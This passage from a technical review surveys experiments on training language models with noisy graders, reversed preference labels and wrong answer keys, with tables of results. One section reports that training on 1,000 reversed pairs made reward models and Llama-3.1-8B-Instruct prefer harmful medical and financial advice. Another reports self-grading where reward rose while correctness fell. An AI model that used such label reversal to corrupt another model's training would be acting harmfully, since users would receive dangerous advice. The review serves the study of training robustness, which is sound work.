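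As with reversed labels, a developer who knows that J is negative can swap the grader's approvals and rejections, which turns a J of −0.4 into +0.4.

### A test on Python programming

Rad and colleagues tested their predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. The model wrote eight programs per problem. The researchers ran each program against unit tests, which check its output on chosen inputs, and then reversed some of the verdicts at random. Training lasted 1,410 steps, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 separate validation problems at the first attempt. The table shows the average over five runs for each grader. The fourth column shows how often each grader would be right, calculated as if 12.8% of the programs were correct.

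| J | True positive rate | False positive rate | Share of the grader's verdicts that are right at the start | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 81% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 91% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 39% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 41% | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the theory in every case. Every grader with a positive J improved the model, the one with a J of zero barely changed it, and the one with a J of −0.1 left it almost unable to solve the problems.

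Accuracy collapsed much faster than the equation predicts. If every problem is treated as average, falling to 0.16% with a J of −0.1 should take more than a thousand times as long as rising to 20.8% with a perfect grader, but in the experiment both happened within 1,410 steps. Rad and colleagues suspect that a length limit was part of the cause. The model may have written longer answers as it got worse, and the software gave zero reward to any answer over the limit, even a correct one. That would have pushed J further below zero. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a negative J is destructive, but the theory doesn't yet explain why accuracy fell so fast.

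False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J. Of the two graders with a J of 0.3, the strict one raised the score by 3.2 points and the lenient one by 1.8. Rad and colleagues relate this to how quickly the last errors disappear, but their theory predicts that those errors disappear faster with the lenient grader. When nearly every output is correct, a grader that never rejects correct work directs all its rejections at the few remaining errors.

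A better explanation is σ at the start of training, when most outputs are wrong. The strict grader approves about 4% of programs, all of them correct, so each approval has a large effect. The lenient grader approves about 74%, and most of those are wrong. According to the equation, the model should initially learn 2.3 times as fast with the strict grader. With groups of eight, that advantage shrinks to about 1.25 times, because the strict grader often rejects the whole group and the model learns nothing from it.

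### Why a grader's raw accuracy can mislead

Two graders in the table were right less than half the time. Training on feedback from the one that was right 39% of the time improved the model, while training on feedback from the one that was right 41% of the time destroyed it, so a developer who chose between them by raw accuracy would have picked the wrong grader.

Raw accuracy is a misleading measure of a grader because it also depends on how many of the outputs are correct. When 90% of outputs are wrong, even a useless grader that rejects everything is 90% accurate. With the same mix of 1,000 outputs, a grader that rejects every correct output and approves 5% of the wrong ones would reject all 100 correct outputs and 855 wrong ones, and approve the other 45. Its accuracy would be 85.5%, but its J would be −0.05, and training would reinforce only wrong outputs.

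The grader's accuracy rises as its feedback drives the model's accuracy towards zero. Once every output is wrong, the grader rejects 95% of them, so it is right 95% of the time. To notice the problem, a developer has to measure the grader's accuracy separately on correct and wrong outputs, which requires a few correct outputs in the sample.

The effect of training on a strict human reviewer's feedback also depends on whether the few outputs the reviewer approves are more likely to be correct than the rest.

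### When training ends too soon

"Rate, not fate" describes what happens if training continues indefinitely, but real training runs are finite. In the Python experiment, no model trained with a noisy grader had caught up with the one trained with a perfect grader after 1,410 steps, and Rad and colleagues take no position on where the scores would have ended up.

Mild grading noise may reduce accuracy only slightly by the time accuracy levels off. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) trained OLMo-2-0425-1B, a one-billion-parameter language model, on grade-school mathematics. With correct grading, 80 steps raised its accuracy from 18.3% to 44.4%. When Hou reversed 10% of the verdicts, two runs kept 91% and 106% of that gain, which is no measurable loss. With 30% reversed, two runs kept 61% and 83% of the gain at step 60, measured on a separate set of questions.

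Hou argues that dividing by the standard deviation cancels the slowdown from random errors. This can't be the whole explanation, because random reversals add their own variation to the rewards, so the standard deviation doesn't shrink in proportion to J. Hou also points to Adam, the algorithm that sets the size of each update. Adam takes larger steps when all adjustments become smaller, which could offset some of the slowdown. The run with correct grading was also already close to levelling off, so a slightly slower run may have had time to catch up.

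Hou's other experiment shows how much the repetition helps. Hou used the same graders once, to choose the best of 32 attempts at each question, instead of training the model. Reversing 10% of the verdicts removed 43% of the possible gain, and reversing 30% removed 86%. A single wrong approval can decide which attempt is chosen, whereas training averages over thousands of verdicts.

Other experiments found lasting losses. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested "rate, not fate" directly by training two small Qwen2.5 models on the same kind of mathematics problems with false positives and false negatives added. Giving the models more attempts per problem did not close the gap in accuracy, even with much more computing power. Rad and colleagues had expected either more attempts or more steps to help. In their equation, though, more attempts only reduce chance variation,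 and accuracy moves further only with more steps. The result therefore weakens the practical advice to make up for a poor grader with computing power, but it doesn't settle where accuracy would end up after very long training.

Gupta and Joshi describe a more serious conflict with the theory. In one study they survey, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of verdicts were reversed. J was 0.4, so the equation predicts slower learning but no collapse. A positive J evidently doesn't guarantee that every model will train stably.

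### Penalties for leaving the starting model

When training includes the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, noise in the grading affects where p settles as well as how fast it moves. Rad and colleagues represent this penalty with a term that pulls p back towards its starting value, and training settles where this pull balances the push from the grader. A weaker grader pushes p less, so p settles closer to where it started.

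The table shows the accuracy at which their equation settles for a model that starts at 20%, with the penalty set so that a perfect grader would bring it to 80%. The graders err equally often in both directions.

| J | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 58% |
| 0.1 | 24% |
| 0 | 20% |
| −0.1 | 17% |
| −0.5 | 11% |

The penalty prevents complete collapse under a misleading grader, but it can't make the grader's feedback improve the model. It also makes the loss from an honest but noisy grader permanent, because extra training only brings the model closer to the same balance. Gupta and Joshi use this to explain a study in which random reversals lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study used a penalty and a fixed amount of training. It also left out clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can move the model. A short run with clipping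 restored recovered about 6 points.

### Problems the model never solves

If p is exactly 1, the equation gives no change, however good the grader is, because reinforcement can make a correct solution more common only if the model sometimes produces one.

Hou encountered this when an unsuitable prompt led the model to answer only 0.08% of questions correctly. At that rate, 99.4% of groups of eight contain no correct answer, so even a perfect grader gives every output in those groups the same reward. Hou calculated that a run of 6,400 groups would include only about 40 that the model could learn from. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the starting accuracy to 18.3%, and about 80% of groups then contained both right and wrong answers.

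When correct answers are rare but not absent, the result of training depends heavily on luck. With a third prompt, the model began at 0.23% accuracy. After identical training, one run reached 8.9% and was still improving, while another reached only 1.3%.

A noisy grader makes problems look informative even when all the model's answers to them are wrong. If the grader approves 10% of wrong answers, then 57% of groups with eight wrong answers will contain at least one approval. The model receives updates from these groups, but they only reinforce wrong answers picked by chance.

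### Graders that get worse as the model improves

So far we have assumed that J is a fixed property of the grader. In practice, it also depends on what the grader has to judge, and a better model makes mistakes that are harder to spot.

Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which a verifier's true negative rate, the share of wrong outputs it rejects, was lower when it checked a stronger model. The case comes from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), in which 15 language models checked one another's work without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. This compares two different models and does not follow one model through training, so it suggests what might happen during reinforcement but doesn't show that it does.

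J can't be higher than the true negative rate, so it was at most 0.68 for the weaker model's solutions and at most 0.17 for the stronger one's. The signal weakened greatly but did not reverse. J would have become negative only if the verifier had approved fewer than 83% of the stronger model's correct solutions, and verifiers in the study approved nearly all correct solutions from strong models. The decline would be hard to see in raw accuracy. If 90% of the stronger model's solutions were correct and the verifier approved all of those, it would be right about 92% of the time.

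Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the kind of mistakes models make. Weak models often contradict themselves, which is easy to notice. Strong models tend to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it, so the solution looks sound. Such mistakes would be harder for a human expert to catch too, although the study tested only language models.

J also depends on how difficult the problems are. On hard mathematics problems, the average of the true positive and true negative rates levelled off at around 0.65 even for the better verifiers, which corresponds to a J of 0.3. On hard language-reasoning problems, the average fell below 0.5, so J was negative. A grader can therefore have a positive J overall and still train the model towards wrong answers on the hardest questions.

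The equation remains valid if J changes during training, because the sign of J at each moment determines whether accuracy rises or falls. Suppose a grader's J falls as the model improves and reaches zero when the model is 70% accurate. Training raises accuracy until it reaches 70%, and lowers it again if it goes higher, because J is then negative. More training therefore keeps accuracy near 70%, where the grader can no longer tell right answers from wrong ones.

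Gupta and Joshi report a training run in which the grader became less reliable as training went on. The model graded itself by treating its own most common answer to each question as correct. Within about 260 steps, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48%, while the average reward kept rising. Self-grading is an extreme case, because an outside expert's judgement would not shift with the model. But the survey also includes a study in which language-model judges that were up to 81% accurate left the model worse than before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Accuracy well above one half before training evidently does not guarantee a positive J during training.

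### An independent check with leaky test suites

Most of these experiments add errors artificially. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studies errors already present in MBPP, a widely used set of programming tasks. Each task comes with about three tests, and some wrong programs pass them all. An extended version has about 105 tests per task. Zhang trained copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on the same 250 tasks, rewarding some copies for passing the original tests and others for passing the extended ones. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main hypotheses and how large a difference would count as meaningful before collecting the data.

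After 400 steps, the model trained with the extended tests was ahead by 0.20 percentage points on new tasks. The statistical upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points, half of Zhang's 1.5-point limit. During training, however, reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests. An audit of all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extended tests found that about 48% were actually wrong. Most of the others failed because of faults in the extended tests or in how they were run.

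This fits the theory's prediction that a grader with a positive J won't make wrong outputs take over. The original tests accepted some wrong programs, but they accepted correct ones more often. But training raised scores on new tasks by only about two points in total, so a loss of 0.75 points would still be roughly a third of the benefit.

Zhang's results depart from the theory in one respect. Under the theory, wrong programs should have become a steadily smaller share of rewarded programs, but that share fell in only one of the three model families tested and stayed flat in the other two. Longer runs of 800 steps in two of the families also showed no growth in the share, although the test in one of them could easily have missed a small rise.

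The likely reason is that a test suite accepts the same wrong program every time, rather than erring at random. On that task, the wrong program gets the same reward as a correct one, so training can't distinguish them. In 12% to 14% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every program that passed them failed the extended tests, so only wrong programs were positively reinforced. The models already produced most of the same wrong outputs before training, which suggests that training preserved old mistakes more than it taught new ones.

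## Experiments that reverse preference labels in language model training

In theory, a language model can still learn from preference labels that are wrong 45% of the time. Gao and colleagues tested this in 2024 by reversing a known share of labels and measuring how much training improved the model.

### The 2024 experiment

The researchers used T5-Large, a language model with 770 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They trained one copy to summarise Reddit posts and another to reply helpfully in a dialogue. For each prompt, the model wrote eight outputs, which the researchers grouped into four pairs. A larger model with 11 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, scored the outputs. The researchers treated the scores from this "gold reward model" as the truth, so they knew the correct label for every pair before they introduced any errors.

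The researchers introduced errors in three ways. Random noise reversed every label with the same probability. For stochastic noise, they divided the gap between the two outputs' scores by a constant and used the Bradley–Terry formula to draw the label, so errors were most frequent on close pairs. For Gaussian noise, they added a random amount to each output's score and picked the output with the higher total, imitating a judge who scores imprecisely. They tuned each kind to produce error rates from 5% to 50%.

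The researchers then trained the model with DPO and compared its outputs with those it wrote before. The win rate is the share of test prompts on which the gold model scored the new output higher, so 50% means training brought no overall improvement.

When the error rate was below 30%, raising it by 10 points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points, but above 40% the same increase could lower the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped in both tasks at a 45% error rate, but at 50% it left the model worse than its untrained baseline.

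The steep drop likely comes from the way errors reduce the value of labels. By the formula for random errors, 100,000 labels are as useful as about 16,000 correct ones at an error rate of 30%, 4,000 at 40%, 1,000 at 45% and none at 50%. A model with plenty of labels loses little when this number falls from 100,000 to 16,000, because the extra labels added little new information, but it loses everything it could have learned from them when the number falls from 4,000 to none.

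At the same error rate, the three kinds of noise did about equal damage. This is surprising because stochastic errors occur mostly in pairs where the choice matters least. The win rate may miss part of the difference, since it counts a narrow win the same as a large one.

### Why coin-flip labels made the model worse

Im and Li's theorem implies that labels that are wrong half the time should move the model towards the better answer as often as away from it, but Gao and colleagues' model got worse. They don't explain why, so the explanation that follows is inference.

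The effects of random labels rarely cancel exactly. If each of 10,000 labels pushes some habit of the model up or down at random, one direction typically gets about 100 (the square root of 10,000) more pushes than the other. The model therefore drifts even though the labels favour neither direction on average. Because the model had already learned to write decent summaries, most random changes make it worse.

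The theorem also counts pairs, whereas the win rate measures the quality of new text, and the two measures can move in opposite directions. When *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* made its extra labels for preference strength uninformative, one version of its method became slightly better at picking the better answer in a pair, but the text it wrote got worse. The paper suggests that this version's accuracy came mainly from how often training used each pair, not from the extra labels.

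Part of the drop below 50% could also come from how Gao and colleagues counted wins. Their formula counts a win only when the new output scores higher, so a tie counts as a loss. If the old and new models wrote the same summary for 2% of prompts and were otherwise equally good, the win rate would be 49%.

### Larger models and graded labels

Im and Li tested their theory on Llama-3.1-8B, which has about ten times as many parameters as T5-Large. They trained it to respond to statements that did or did not express a certain attitude, such as a desire to remove safety precautions or a willingness to make acausal trades, which are deals with agents that one can't communicate with but whose choices one can predict. They used DPO and two similar methods, raised the error rate from 0 to 50% in steps of 5 percentage points, and averaged the results of ten runs.

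Accuracy held up longer for acausal trades than for safety precautions. The main difference was in the model's internal representations of the statements. Before training, the average representations of the two groups of statements were 18.3 units apart for acausal trades and 5.1 for safety precautions. A smaller Llama model separated both sets less clearly and was the least robust to errors, while a version already trained to follow instructions separated them best and was the most robust. The same error rate can therefore harm training on one subject but not another, even in the same model.

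This robustness would become harmful if most labels were wrong. Im and Li stopped at 50% errors, but by the symmetry in their theorem, if 40% errors hardly matter on a subject, 60% errors would teach the model the opposite almost perfectly.

Afsharrad and colleagues also used Llama-3.1-8B, which they trained as a reward model on seven-level labels. For each share of labels that they replaced at random, the table gives the errors this caused and the reward model's accuracy. RewardBench and RM-Bench test whether a reward model scores better answers higher than worse ones.

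| Labels replaced | Labels reversed | Labels turned into ties | RewardBench accuracy | RM-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 11% | 4% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 21% | 7% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 32% | 11% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 43% | 14% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

If each tie counts as half an error, the error rates are 12.5%, 25%, 37.5% and 50%. Accuracy on RewardBench fell by 12 points as the error rate rose from zero to 37.5%, then by another 19 as it rose to 50%. Gao and colleagues found a similarly steep drop with a different model and method. At 25% replacement, performance matched the clean baseline on RM-Bench, but accuracy on RewardBench fell by about 4 points, although Afsharrad and colleagues describe performance at that level as matching the baseline.

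The accuracy of 0.452 on RM-Bench is below the chance level of 0.5, although random labels don't favour wrong answers. Accuracy on single categories varied even more, from 0.398 on safety questions in RM-Bench to 0.668 on reasoning in RewardBench. One would expect this if random labels give a reward model accidental biases that help on some tests and hurt on others.

In another test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels one level up or down at random. Even when they moved every label, accuracy on RewardBench was 0.846, the same as with clean labels. They credit their method, which learns where the boundaries between levels lie. But moving a label one level can at most turn a slight preference into a tie or a tie into a slight preference, so it never reverses which answer is better. Experts probably do far less harm when they disagree about how much better an answer is than when they disagree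 about which answer is better.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* reports a 2026 experiment that trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on preference labels, some of them reversed. The researchers compared the results with the same model after two passes through correct labels, so a win rate of 50% means no loss. As they reversed more labels, the win rate of ordinary DPO fell to 45.9%, 41.7% and 34.5%. A single pass through the correct labels gave 37.8%, so stopping early lowered the win rate more than the two milder levels of error did. A second pass helped even at the highest level of error, which suggests that the model wasn't yet memorising wrong labels to any great extent.

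Errors can be more damaging when a separate reward model learns from them first. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), a language model won 74.3% of its comparisons when its reward model had learned from clean labels, but 48.7% when 30% of those labels had been reversed. With the noisy reward model, quality also declined late in training, while the language model drifted further from its starting point, so stopping earlier would have avoided some of the damage. Random errors in 30% of labels shouldn't reverse which answer scores higher on average, but they leave the reward model with scattered mistakes, and reinforcement learning favours any output that scores too high.

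### When every label is reversed

Most of these experiments reverse no more than 50% of the labels. Puri and Prakash trained reward models on 1,000 reversed pairs, and the models learned to score harmful advice above sound advice. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct directly on the same pairs with DPO, then checked which answer in each test pair it was more likely to write, after adjusting for length.

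| Model | Harmful answer preferred, after medical training pairs | Harmful answer preferred, after financial training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 25% |
| Language model after DPO | 67% | 71% |
| Reward model | 88% | 98% |

These averages cover eight subjects, so the reversal spread well beyond the subject of the training pairs. After training on medical pairs, for example, the language model preferred the harmful answer in 70% of legal pairs, up from 15%. The same training had less effect on another model, Qwen3-8B, which preferred the harmful answer in at most 49% of pairs in every subject.

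The language models may have learned the reversed preference just as well despite the smaller effect, because DPO only rewards changes relative to the starting model. Suppose a model is initially ten times less likely to write the harmful answer than the sound one, and training makes the harmful answer five times more likely relative to the sound one. The model has learned the reversed preference, but it is still twice as likely to write the sound answer. A capable starting model therefore gives some protection against reversed labels, but more training could remove it. Puri and Prakash point out that this test compares the probabilities of answers the model never has to write, so it doesn't measure how often the model would give harmful advice.

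Real labels can also be wrong more often than right. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, a 2026 study of robot control, compared human labels with the formula that defines success on each task. On two datasets of a simulated hand handling a pen, the labels contradicted the formula 55% and 60% of the time. The people may have been judging something the formula doesn't measure, such as how natural the movement looked, but their labels were still misleading for a robot trained to satisfy the formula.

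### Whether the "correct" labels are correct

The error rates in these experiments are meaningful only to the extent that the original labels are accurate. Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model both to label the pairs and to grade the results. If it gave higher scores to long summaries, a model that learned to write long summaries would have counted as improved. At best, their results show how well a model learns another model's preferences from noisy labels.

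Model judges also disagree with one another. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, the gold judge and GPT-4.1-mini agreed on 69% of 512 prompts. If the two were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each would be right about 81% of the time, or less if they tended to make the same mistakes.

A further problem is that existing datasets already contain some wrong labels. *PLC-DPO* (2026) checked 8,000 unaltered pairs from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and found that 22.9% of the labels conflicted with an independent reward model's scores. If those scores were always right, reversing another 20% of the labels at random would raise the error rate to about 34%, since some reversals would correct existing mistakes. The true figure is probably lower, because the scores are sometimes wrong too. Still, a supposedly clean baseline may contain many errors,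 and a study that reports 20% noise may be testing much more. Im and Li avoided a popular dataset of human preferences for this reason.

The planted errors are also mostly independent of one another. Even the Gaussian noise that Gao and colleagues use to represent imperfect reward models adds a new random error for every output, whereas a real reward model or expert tends to misjudge similar outputs in the same way. Gao and colleagues conclude that the rate of noise matters more than its type, but all three of their types consist of errors that largely cancel out over many pairs. Their result that training still helps at 45% noise therefore doesn't carry over to experts who share a misconception.

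### Repairs that failed and repairs that worked

Gao and colleagues first tried regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. They raised β, which strengthens DPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model. This didn't help, and sometimes hurt, because a stronger penalty limits good changes as well as bad ones. If 40% of the labels on a clear-cut pair are wrong, doubling β from 0.5 to 1 reduces the factor by which training multiplies the odds of the better answer from 2.25 to 1.5.

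Gao and colleagues also increased dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and performance fell significantly. In robot control, however, *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) found that dropout helped when 20–30% of the labels were wrong. The harm from dropout may therefore be specific to language models or to Gao and colleagues' set-up.

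Filtering helped with some kinds of error but not others. Gao and colleagues removed pairs whose scores were so close that the Bradley–Terry formula gave the higher-scoring output less than an 80% chance of winning. This discarded more than half the data but consistently improved results with stochastic and Gaussian noise, because those errors are concentrated on close pairs. With the stochastic setting that produced 30% errors on summaries, a pair half a point apart got the wrong label 43% of the time, and a pair four points apart 9% of the time. Filtering didn't help with random noise, which affects clear-cut pairs just as often. Raising the threshold to 99% made results worse for every kind of noise because too little data remained.

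The filter had an unrealistic advantage because it used the gold reward model to decide which pairs were close. A developer with access to such a model could correct the labels with it and wouldn't need the filter.

More recent methods try to find individual errors without a gold model. The method in *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates the probability that each label is reversed. A pair with an estimate of exactly 50% has no effect on training, and a higher estimate can push the model towards the answer the expert rejected. Robust DPO, by contrast, applies one error rate to every pair.

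Wrong labels are difficult to find. *PLC-DPO* reversed 20% of the labels and then estimated each label's probability of being wrong. The estimates averaged 47% for the reversed labels and 20% for the untouched ones. In a random pair of one reversed and one untouched label, the reversed label had the higher estimate 73% of the time. That is enough to reduce the influence of bad labels but not to identify them reliably. Some of the untouched labels with high estimates were probably wrong too. Delaying the correction by lengthening the initial warm-up from 7% to 30% of training raised the average score on three benchmarks from 71.0 to 73.6, perhaps because the model's judgement had more time to develop.

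A small set of trusted labels can help estimate the errors in noisy data. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept 5% of each dataset clean and added errors to the rest. Each label approved or rejected a single answer, and some answers were more likely than others to be mislabeled. CleanRM estimates how often each answer would be wrongly rejected or wrongly approved, choosing these rates so that the corrected labels resemble the trusted labels on similar answers. It then trains a reward model with a loss that corrects for the estimated errors.

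The table shows how well the resulting reward models predicted clean labels on three datasets. The measure, R², is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model that always predicts the average, and negative for a model that does worse than that.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all answers | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
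| SelectiveRM | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Trusted labels account for only part of the improvement. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents SelectiveRM, which uses no trusted labels and is designed to leave out answers whose labels conflict with those of similar answers. On HelpSteer, it closed most of the gap between no correction and CleanRM, and it beat several older methods that did use trusted labels. Estimating a separate error rate for each answer also mattered, as the second row shows.

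The better reward models led to safer language models. On HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, Qwen3-8B responded safely 79.4% of the time after training with CleanRM's reward model and 66.5% after training with the uncorrected one. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 69.6% and 52.2%. Another language model judged which responses were safe.

Pan and colleagues varied the error rate only up to 20%, far from the range where Gao and colleagues saw the steepest losses. At 20% on PKU-SafeRLHF, adding more trusted labels barely helped. CleanRM's correction divides by one minus the sum of an answer's two error rates, which is Youden's index (J) for that answer. It is therefore guaranteed to recover the right loss on average only if J is positive for every answer. This guarantee covers experts who are weak on some kinds of answer, but not experts who mislead on them.

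## Experiments with wrong answer keys and faulty graders in reasoning training

Developers often train models to reason by checking their final answers against a key, which may contain mistakes. In 2025, several experiments seemed to show that such mistakes hardly matter. Models got better at mathematics even when every answer in the key was supposedly wrong, or when the grader marked answers at random. Later studies traced part of that improvement to the choice of models and test questions, and found that wrong keys do real damage. A key with no right answers should have ruined the models completely, but these studies left unexplained why it didn't.

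### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and several different graders. They tested it on MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 problems. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of them.

| What the grader rewarded | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
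| The model's own most common answer, right or wrong | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Half of all responses, chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Any response with an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The researchers built the key of wrong answers by taking the model's most common answer to each training question and keeping only the questions where an automatic check marked that answer wrong. Training then rewarded the model for giving those wrong answers.

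Grading answers by coin flip produced almost three quarters of the gain from a correct answer key. This is the strangest result, because a coin-flip grader has a J of zero, and in the analysis by Rad and colleagues only chance can then change accuracy.

The effect was largely confined to one family of models. Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight more models. With random or wrong rewards, the scores of the Llama and OLMo models among them nearly always stayed flat or fell. The gains also shrank on newer questions. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, a correct answer key had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

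### Why coin flips raised the score

Shao and colleagues suspected that training had brought out a skill the model already had. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. It was right 61% of the time with code and 28% without. After training with coin-flip rewards, it used code in about 95% of its answers.

To test whether the code caused the improvement, the researchers made the untrained model begin every answer with a statement that it would use Python. This alone raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%, an increase about 70% as large as the gain from coin flips. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, so bringing out this habit would not have helped Llama.

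Shao and colleagues suggest that coin-flip rewards can favour some habits because of clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can move the model. Suppose the limit is 20% and the model currently gives some word a probability of 90%. Downward pushes stop having any effect once the probability falls below 72%, but upward pushes never reach their limit because a 20% increase would take the probability above 100%. Random rewards push up and down equally often, so words that were already likely tend to become more likely. When the researchers removed clipping, coin flips produced no reliable improvement in 650 steps, and performance in separate runs rose or fell by chance.

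*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation. As Gupta and Joshi summarise it, the bias from clipping is too small to act as a learning signal, and models outside the Qwen family can also gain from random rewards if they are strong enough. On this view, clipping mainly makes the model's outputs less varied.

Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem 54.6% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B only 3.8%. On a new benchmark that the models could not have memorised, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examined the network's internals and concluded that spurious rewards activate memorised answers. But it counted a question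 as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what it set out to show.

The starting score may also have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained with reinforcement learning should at least beat the same model with a better prompt, which requires no training. Shao and colleagues themselves found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B is very sensitive to prompts, and that even meaningless placeholder text could raise its score considerably.

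These explanations are compatible. Random rewards could push the model towards whatever it already tends to write, whether that is useful code, a remembered solution or a tidier format, without containing any information about mathematics. Shao and colleagues say in the abstract of their 2026 revision that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models need not reflect a genuine improvement in ability. A higher score after training is therefore weak evidence that the feedback was good, unless the same training with random feedback produces a smaller gain.

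### Wrong answers that were right

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked by hand 20 answers from the supposedly wrong key and found that eight were correct. Some questions had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the automatic check had failed to recognise the right answer in a different notation.

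To remove these mistakes, Zhu and Kang asked GPT-5 Pro for every valid answer to each question, then used a symbolic checker and a GPT-5 judge to find matches. They removed 16.4% of the questions, which left 12,769. They found no errors by the judge in a final sample of 100, so its error rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence.

They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B again. With the cleaned wrong key, it scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with a correct key, 10.0 points lower on AIME and 8.5 points lower on AMC, another set of competition problems. Compared with a model rewarded only for putting an answer in the box, it scored about the same or up to 5.6 points lower.

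Single-attempt accuracy doesn't show some of the damage. The model trained on wrong answers did slightly better than before training when given one attempt per problem, but it could solve fewer problems when given several attempts, by up to 6.1 points. Its responses were also 5% to 24% shorter than those of models trained on correct answers.

Zhu and Kang conclude that the earlier claims of robustness are invalid, but this is only partly true for the wrong key. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, training on wrong answers scored 5 points lower on MATH-500 than training on correct ones. With the cleaned key, the gap was 9 points. The accidental right answers may account for much of the difference between the two gaps, although the studies also trained for different lengths of time. Even so, training on the cleaned key didn't lower single-attempt accuracy below its starting point. The accidental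 right answers also don't affect the coin-flip result, because coin-flip grading doesn't use the key.

Random answers did much more harm. Zhu and Kang replaced the answer to each question with a random whole number, for example between 1 and 1,000. The model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below its untrained baseline, even though they stopped this run early because trial runs had collapsed.

They also varied the share of wrong answers in the key. Averaged over their benchmarks, accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. It fell steadily in between, without the sudden drop around 50% seen in the experiments with reversed preference labels. This makes sense because a random guess at a question with many possible answers is right far less than half the time, and wrong answers to different questions don't all push the model the same way.

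Five modified training algorithms failed to make up for the errors in the answer key. With half the answers wrong, they scored 3.1 to 7.3 points lower than ordinary GRPO with a correct key. One of the algorithms corrects for a known error rate, and it didn't help even when Zhu and Kang gave it the true rate. Such a correction assumes every question is equally likely to have a wrong answer, so it can rescale the rewards but not identify which questions have the wrong key.

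### Human mistakes in a database dataset

Researchers planted or generated the errors in these mathematics experiments. Zhu and Kang also studied mistakes that people had made in BIRD, a dataset for training models to turn questions into database queries. For each of 600 randomly sampled examples, one author proposed any correction needed and a second author checked it. They corrected 372 examples, or 62%.

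The researchers trained five models on the original sample and on the corrected one. The models were much larger than those in the mathematics experiments, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters. Correcting the examples raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points on test questions whose errors others had already fixed.

This is the most direct evidence here about human expertise, because the errors came from real annotators struggling with ambiguous questions. But the comparison is with the clean baseline, so it shows how much the errors reduced performance, not whether training on the original sample was worse than no training. It also shows that carefully checking 600 examples can make them considerably more useful for training.

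### Keys and graders that are wrong some of the time

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found much greater tolerance of wrong rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, on 57,000 mathematics problems. For a random share of the questions, they reversed the reward on every attempt, so wrong answers earned 1 and right answers earned 0. With 40% of questions reversed, the model's best score on MATH-500 was 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with no reversals. With 50% reversed, training failed.

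The model had started at about 5%, and the errors removed about 5% of its total gain. But the same model scored 41.6% before training in Shao and colleagues' tests, which used a different prompt, so much of the rise from 5% probably came from learning to finish an answer in the expected form. Measured from 41.6%, the errors removed about 11% of the gain. Lv and colleagues also report peak scores, which would not show any later decline.

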